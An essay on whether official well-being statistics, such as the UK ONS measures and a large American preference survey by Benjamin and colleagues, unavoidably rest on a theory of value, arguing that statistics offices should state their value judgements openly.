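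The survey in "Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction" required a list of aspects of well-being, which the researchers had to compile first. They took 136 aspects from large surveys, psychologists' scales, works by economists, psychologists and philosophers, and their own introspection and discussions. They worded each one so that having more of it would conventionally be considered desirable, as in "not feeling anxious". They hoped that a long list would minimise the influence of their own beliefs, and it probably helps. But they used only English-language sources, and they acknowledge that racist aims and other "dirty" wishes are mostly missing from those sources.

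The researchers' treatment of religion shows how much is decided by whoever writes the list. Many writers consider religion important to well-being, so the researchers divided it into 15 aspects that many non-religious people also value, such as having people around you who share your beliefs and interests. This lets everyone answer the same questions. But if a woman goes to church because she thinks God deserves worship, the list may include the benefits she gets from going but not her reason for going.

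In December 2011 the researchers surveyed a sample of American adults online. They analysed answers from 4,608 people, excluding those who had finished in under eight minutes. The sample wasn't random, but it roughly resembled the adult population, though it included too many people who were married, white or college-educated.

Each screen described two options that would affect the respondent's life for the next four years and differed in two, three, four or six aspects. One option might rate "much higher" on her health and the other "somewhat higher" on her family's happiness. She marked which she preferred and how strongly. Because a computer chose the aspects and ratings at random, the researchers could estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices on average.

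Both the ratings and the choices are on scales from −1 to 1, with "much higher" counting as 1 and "somewhat higher" as 0.83. The estimated weights were 0.42 for health and 0.43 for the family's happiness. The balance in the example is therefore 1 × 0.42 − 0.83 × 0.43, or about 0.06, a very slight preference for the healthier option.

The aspect with the highest weight, at 0.46, was "the overall well-being of you and your family". The family's happiness and the respondent's health came next, followed by being a good, moral person and living by one's own values (0.40) and the quality of family relationships (0.37). As far as the researchers knew, no large survey had asked about either of the top two aspects.

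In April 2011, ONS began asking four questions in a survey that reached 200,000 adults a year. They covered how satisfied people were with their lives, whether they felt the things they did were worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before. The closest equivalents on the American list ranked 11th, 20th, 39th and 92nd out of 108. An office that asked only these four questions would miss most of what the American respondents ranked highest.

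Social status, power over others, fame after death and having a higher income than other people had the lowest weights, which were negative or close to zero. Other research suggests that people care a lot about status, so Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. They don't think this is necessarily a drawback, since such preferences may be a better guide to welfare than the ones that explain behaviour.

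### Splitting an aspect and leaving one out

Suppose an office compares two towns on health and relationships, scoring each out of 10 and giving both the same weight.

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 8 | 5 |
| Relationships | 5 | 7 |
| Average of the two | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Average if "family" and "friends" replace "relationships" | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Health alone | 8 | 5 |

Northtown leads on the original list. If the office splits relationships into two items, family and friends, and each town scores the same on both as it did on relationships, Southtown overtakes it. The ranking changes, although nobody's life has, because relationships now make up two-thirds of the total instead of half. If the office leaves relationships out, Northtown is far ahead.

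Taking the weights from people's choices should solve the problem of splitting if people judge each item separately. Residents who care equally about health and about relationships as a whole will then give family and friends each half the weight they give health, and Northtown will lead as before. But a resident who is asked about her family may think of her social life in general, and do so again when asked about her friends. Both items then get the same weight as health, and Southtown leads.

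Benjamin and colleagues propose a test for such overlap. Researchers would measure how much health people would give up for better family relationships alone, for better friendships alone, and for both together. If each improvement is worth 4 units of health and the pair is worth 8, the two items don't overlap. If the pair is worth only 5, people have counted 3 units twice. The test depends on respondents interpreting the joint improvement as intended, and Benjamin and colleagues left the wording that would ensure this to later work.

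No weighting can fully make up for an omission, because people can't state a trade-off involving something missing from the survey. An item on the list can partly stand in for a missing one, though. Suppose health and relationships matter equally, and in past years each extra point of health came with half a point of relationships. An index of health alone will then track the full index best if health has a weight of 1.5. But if a new drug raises health by a point without changing relationships, the health-only index will rise by 1.5 and the full one by only 1. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the full list every few rounds.

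An office could avoid making a list by asking people only how satisfied they are with their lives. *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* explains that this appeals even to those who don't think well-being consists of satisfaction, because they can treat the answer as the person's own overall assessment, which already takes everything else into account. Yet the American respondents gave ten other aspects more weight than satisfaction with life. A mother may knowingly accept a less satisfying life so that her children will be happier, and her answer to the single question would show only that she is less satisfied.

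### Asking the public what to measure

Britain consulted the public on what its well-being statistics should cover. In November 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, invited the National Statistician to develop measures of national well-being, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) spent nearly five months asking people "What matters to you?" It held 175 events attended by about 7,250 people, received more than 7,900 completed questionnaires, and counted about 34,000 contributions in all.

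The questionnaire offered a ready-made list of answers. The most common choices were health, good connections with friends and family, good connections with a partner, job satisfaction and economic security, and the condition of the environment. People could also write in their own words, and far more of them than ONS expected mentioned belief or religion, particularly Christianity. Most of those who wrote about the environment wanted good green spaces near their homes and said less about wider environmental problems. The count of ticks therefore could not show whether someone who chose "environment" was thinking of the local park or the climate.

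ONS warned that the contributors didn't necessarily represent the population. The contributions can't show whether religion mattered to more people than statisticians had thought or whether believers were more willing to write in. ONS then selected its measures using its own criteria, including accuracy, comparability with other countries, and acceptance by experts and the public.

After a review in 2022 and 2023, ONS increased the number of measures from 44 to 60. Its *UK Measures of National Well-being framework user guide* (2026) lists them under ten topics, including health, relationships, personal finance and governance. None of them is about religion. The eight measures under "environment" include greenhouse gas emissions, recycling and the abundance of threatened wildlife. They don't include access to a park, although a measure under another topic covers whether people have recently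 visited green spaces.

A statistics office could have good grounds for leaving religion out. An official statistic usually treats movement in one direction as an improvement, and people disagree about whether more churchgoing would be one. But an office that left religion out for this reason would be relying on a normative theory, that the state shouldn't take sides about religion. The theory is respectable, and the office could state it in a sentence.

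Since February 2026 the ONS has updated its full set of 60 measures only once a year and published seven headline measures every quarter. Heys (2026) explains in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being* that the ONS made the change because, when only some of the measures were up to date, nobody could predict whether the rest would show the same trend. The seven headline measures are life satisfaction, trust in other people, self-reported health, the share of young people not in education, employment or training, GDP per head, trust in government, and an environmental measure. Heys describes them as proxies or leading signals for wider areas of life.

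ONS used five criteria to help choose its seven headline measures: quarterly data, coverage of the whole country, high quality, international comparability, and ease of understanding. All five are sensible, but none concerns how much people care about what is measured. Connections with friends and family were among the most popular answers in 2011, yet they have no headline measure unless trust in other people counts as one. A practical requirement can therefore determine what the public hears about each quarter as firmly as a philosophical doctrine could.

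The environmental measure was greenhouse gas emissions per head until ONS paused the quarterly estimates. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), the September bulletin, instead uses the share of energy from low-carbon sources, which rose from 19.6% to 21.2% in a year. The new measure can improve while the old one worsens. If a country's energy use grows from 100 units, 20 of them low-carbon, to 120 units, 26 of them low-carbon, the low-carbon share rises from 20% to about 22%, but energy use from other sources also rises, from 80 units to 94.

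ONS also has to decide which changes are good. The September bulletin classes each change as positive, negative or neither, "based on the sentiment of the measure". A fall in low life satisfaction is easy to class as positive. A rise in trust in government would presumably count as positive too, but if ministers had been lying, it would be better for the public to notice and trust them less. ONS's annual update, *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026), is more explicit about inflation. It treats a rate one point above the 2% target the same as one a point below. Because the rule is stated, people who disagree with it, such as a pensioner who would welcome falling prices, can see exactly what to object to.

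ONS doesn't combine its measures into one figure, and in 2011 fewer than a fifth of those who answered the questionnaire wanted it to. Other people combine them instead. On the day the first headline figures came out, the foundation Carnegie UK announced in *Life in UK not improving for average person, official statistics show* (2026) that life was not getting better. It acknowledged that GDP per head had returned to its pre-pandemic level, but noted that fewer people felt healthy and that trust in government had fallen. The verdict may be right, but it requires giving the bad news more weight than the good, and the official figures came with no weights. Benjamin and colleagues had observed that users tend to supply their own weights when statisticians decline to.

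### The case for stating values openly

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that social scientists can't keep values out of their work and should therefore state them as premises. Hidden values distort research and can't be checked, but readers who know the premises can reject them or work out what would follow from different ones. Myrdal thought the premises had to be values that people in the society actually held. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of the treatment of black Americans, he used the ideals of liberty and equal opportunity that the United States professed. Even a reader who didn't share those ideals could learn from the book how far the country fell short of them.

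In her 2018 article *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements that mix fact and value in this way "mixed claims". "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example, because one needs evidence about commuters to establish it and a view of what well-being is to understand it. A researcher could try to remove the value judgement by claiming only that long commutes reduce well-being if well-being is satisfaction with life, but a transport minister deciding whether to build a railway can't use that conclusion until somebody accepts the definition. Alexandrova argues that scientists should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them properly.

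Alexandrova (2018) proposes three rules: find the value judgements that a method presupposes, check whether they hold despite people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. We can apply these rules to the headline measure of young people not in education, employment or training. The figure was 13.0% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% five years earlier, and ONS classes this as a negative change.

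The measure covers everyone aged 16 to 24 who is neither working nor studying, including a 23-year-old woman who stays at home to look after her baby. Counting her as part of a problem presupposes that a job or a course would be better, for her or for the country. When the American respondents voted on imaginary national policies, conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children 8th and liberals ranked it 111th. British opinion may differ, but views of a good life clearly diverge on this subject, so the presupposition fails the second rule. The presupposition matters much less for a young man who has applied for fifty jobs, since hardly anyone thinks his position is good. ONS could follow the third rule by asking young parents how they see their situation, and could then report them separately.

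According to *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova's summary of part of her book, the legitimacy of research on well-being depends on openness, on including the relevant parties and on paying attention to conflicts between values, rather than on getting well-being right. This makes the disclosure claim easier to meet, because a statistical office can publish its figures without first settling what well-being is. It also makes legitimacy depend heavily on consultation. The national debate included thousands of people, but ONS wrote the list of answers, sorted the free comments into themes and chose the measures.

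### Thermometers and preferences

A defender of preferences can accept the points above about lists and weights and still deny that preferences themselves depend on a theory. People who make thermometers rely on physics to know that mercury expands steadily as it warms, but a thermometer still measures the water's temperature, which would be the same if nobody had a theory of heat. Similarly, a researcher may need a theory to think of asking about health and family, but whether a woman would give up some of her health for her family's happiness is a fact about her that doesn't depend on the theory.

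The need to select questions shows only that someone's set of recorded preferences reflects a theory. Edelman and colleagues go further and conclude from it that preferences are never theory-neutral, but the preferences in the set may be genuine, and two researchers with opposite views of the good life could ask the same woman the same question and get the same answer.

The comparison with temperature helps less with an index than with single answers. A meteorologist who puts most of her thermometers in cities will overestimate a country's average temperature, but she can correct the error, because every place has a temperature whether or not she measures it and she knows how much land each thermometer has to represent. A statistician who asks mostly about money has nothing like land area to show him how much of well-being he has missed. He can consult more people and add questions, but he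 needs a view of what matters to decide when the list is complete.

Respondents may also not always have a preference before they are asked. Few people have considered how much calm they would give up for more independence. A respondent asked to choose may work out an answer on the spot, and might have given a different one if the previous question had been about her children. Benjamin and colleagues concede that their central assumption, that stated preferences are an unbiased measure of true ones, is "surely wrong", although they found no systematic difference between people's earlier and later answers. A cold thermometer also changes what it measures, by slightly cooling a cup of tea, but physicists can calculate by how much. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova observes that researchers agree that measurement needs a numerical scale that adequately represents the quantity, but disagree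 about what would justify one.

Even a perfect measurement would not refute the dependence claim, because that claim is about action. A bath thermometer can show that the water is at 41°C, but whether to put a baby in it also depends on what is good for babies.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Some people who accept the dependence claim think that announcing the theory would do harm. If ONS declared that it measured loneliness because human contact was among the most important things in life, every charity and trade association would have a reason to lobby for a similar declaration about its own cause. Benjamin and colleagues discuss a related worry, which they credit to the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer. Once an index guides policy, politicians may choose questions and weights that make them look good, and members of the public may adjust their answers to get what they want. Benjamin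 and colleagues reply that standard procedures would remove much of the politicians' freedom to choose, as they do for GDP and unemployment.

Secrecy would not prevent this kind of capture, because ministers and officials can find out how an index works even if the public can't. Keeping the values unstated therefore protects a statistic from outside pressure groups but leaves it exposed to the government whose record it is supposed to show. Secrecy could be safer in a country with a weak press and one dominant lobby, but in general openness seems the smaller risk.

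Stated values can also look more exact than they are. The American survey gave health a weight of 0.42 and being a good person a weight of 0.40, each with a standard error of about 0.017. If the errors are independent, the gap between the weights is smaller than its own standard error, so the survey can't show which matters more to people. An office that published 0.42 as the weight the nation gives to health would be claiming more precision than the survey supports.

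A statistics office could avoid this by replacing the ranking with a sentence such as "Northtown leads Southtown by three points on health and trails by two on relationships, so it comes out ahead unless relationships count more than one and a half times as much as health." Readers could then see which judgement decides the comparison and how strongly they would have to hold it, and the office would not be claiming that anybody has measured the right weight. With 60 measures there would be far too many such sentences, but an office could write them for the comparisons that newspapers are likely to make.

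People can also agree on a measure when they disagree about why it matters. A hedonist wants less loneliness because it is painful, a Catholic because people are made for fellowship, and a Treasury official because lonely people visit the doctor more often. All three support ONS's measure of the share of adults who often or always feel lonely, which was 6.1% in April 2026. The lawyer Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement and thinks pluralist societies depend on them. If ONS had to adopt one of the three reasons, the other two people might withdraw their support.

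This is a convincing argument against demanding a complete theory, and Alexandrova would not demand one. According to a review of her book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, she holds that theories such as hedonism can inspire the tools of well-being research but can't justify them. ONS can state only the premise that the three people share, that less loneliness is an improvement. That premise is enough until their different reasons lead them to different judgments. If a pill removed the feeling of loneliness from people who still saw nobody for weeks, measured loneliness would fall. The hedonist would be pleased but the Catholic would be appalled, and they would then have to discuss what the measure was for.

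### Preferences as the fairest standard

The best defence of using preferences in public statistics appeals to fairness. Some citizens live for surfing, others for prayer, money or their grandchildren. A government that ranked these ideals would treat some people as mistaken about their own lives, but it needn't rank them if it counts everybody's preferences equally. Benjamin and colleagues defend their survey partly in this way, favouring what people say they care about over the opinions of "experts" (their inverted commas). *Preferences as fairness judgments*, which reviews the normative frameworks used to justify collecting preferences, goes further by developing an alternative in which the preferences people express are themselves judgements about what is fair.

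The argument relies on fairness between citizens, which is a normative idea, so it is consistent with the dependence claim. It also supports disclosure. A surfer who learns that the official index gives surfing no weight will want to know why, and telling him "we asked everyone and counted each answer once" is better than giving no explanation.

A statistics office can more easily be fair in weighting the items on a well-being survey than in choosing them. If no item covers surfing, the surfer's preferences don't count, even if the office treats all the answers equally. The office can't avoid choosing items by declining to list the parts of a good life. *Determinants of Well-Being* notes that the preference-based view doesn't define such parts, but that it usually goes together with the assumption that more consumption is better, other things equal. An economist who makes that assumption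 has put consumption on the list.

Averaging can also produce a weight that represents hardly anyone. When Americans voted on imaginary policies, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first, and conservatives ranked it 113th. A single national weight would fall somewhere between the two groups' weights. Benjamin and colleagues pooled all their respondents because they had limited resources, but they say that governments should avoid doing so. They would prefer to give each person an index with her own weights. The government would still have to combine these indexes, and so would face Robbins's old difficulty of comparing one person's gain with another's. It could count everyone equally, but people who think that the worst-off should count for more would find that unfair.

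### Whether reasons would make the task easier

An office could instead collect people's reasons for caring about things. ONS came close in 2011, when it read thousands of comments in people's own words. The comments on green space improved its measure, and reasons could have improved it further. A count of visits is a fair guide to how well a park serves people who want somewhere for their children to run about, but the park may serve people who want quiet less well as visits increase.

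People whom a survey item groups together can also differ in their reasons, as Ana, Ben and Clara did. One person might want neighbours who share her values, beliefs and interests because she would like someone to sing with, and another because he dislikes foreigners. The office would then have to decide whether the second reason should count.

So a value-as-reasons account carries the same burden, and in one respect a heavier one. An office that uses preferences can rely largely on a general rule, such as counting every answer once, but an office that uses reasons has to judge them one by one. It must decide whether "somewhere quiet" and "somewhere to think" are the same reason, and whether a reason that a thousand people mention matters more than one that ten mention. It also has to make these decisions the same way every year, or it can't tell whether anything has improved. Statisticians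 would probably do best to use reasons to choose and word their questions, and people's choices to set the weights.

### What is unavoidable

Critics who call a theory of value unavoidable may be making a claim about logic, practice or ethics, and the evidence for each is different.

The dependence claim is about logic. The ONS needs some view about what matters to call a change positive, whether or not its statisticians have ever thought about it, and the objections about thermometers and fairness don't change that. But a minimal rule such as "count every answer once" is enough to satisfy the claim, as with the waiter who brings what the customer ordered.

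In practice, people can name the theory only in part. The American researchers could identify their reliance on English sources and the absence of "dirty" wishes, but they could not list aspects that none of them had thought of. Assumptions that everyone in an office shares are the hardest for that office to notice, which is the best argument for consulting outsiders. Consultation takes money and time, though, and eventually another round may turn up very little. It is therefore reasonable to demand an honest search for the values behind a statistic, but not a full account of them.

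Whether statisticians owe anyone a statement of their values is an ethical question, and the answer depends on what they do with their figures. A father working out which of two beaches his family would enjoy more owes nobody an account of his assumptions. A researcher who tries out an index on volunteers owes her readers enough detail to check her results. ONS tells at least 60 million people how their lives are going, at their expense and under the authority of the state, and its figures may change government policy. ONS owes those people a statement of its values because they can contest a judgement about their lives only if they know it has been made.

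ONS already meets part of this obligation by publishing its definitions and selection criteria. It could meet most of the rest by adding two or three lines beside each measure to say which direction it counts as an improvement, why, and who might reasonably disagree. The woman at home with her baby could then read why ONS counts her situation as a bad sign, and write in to object.
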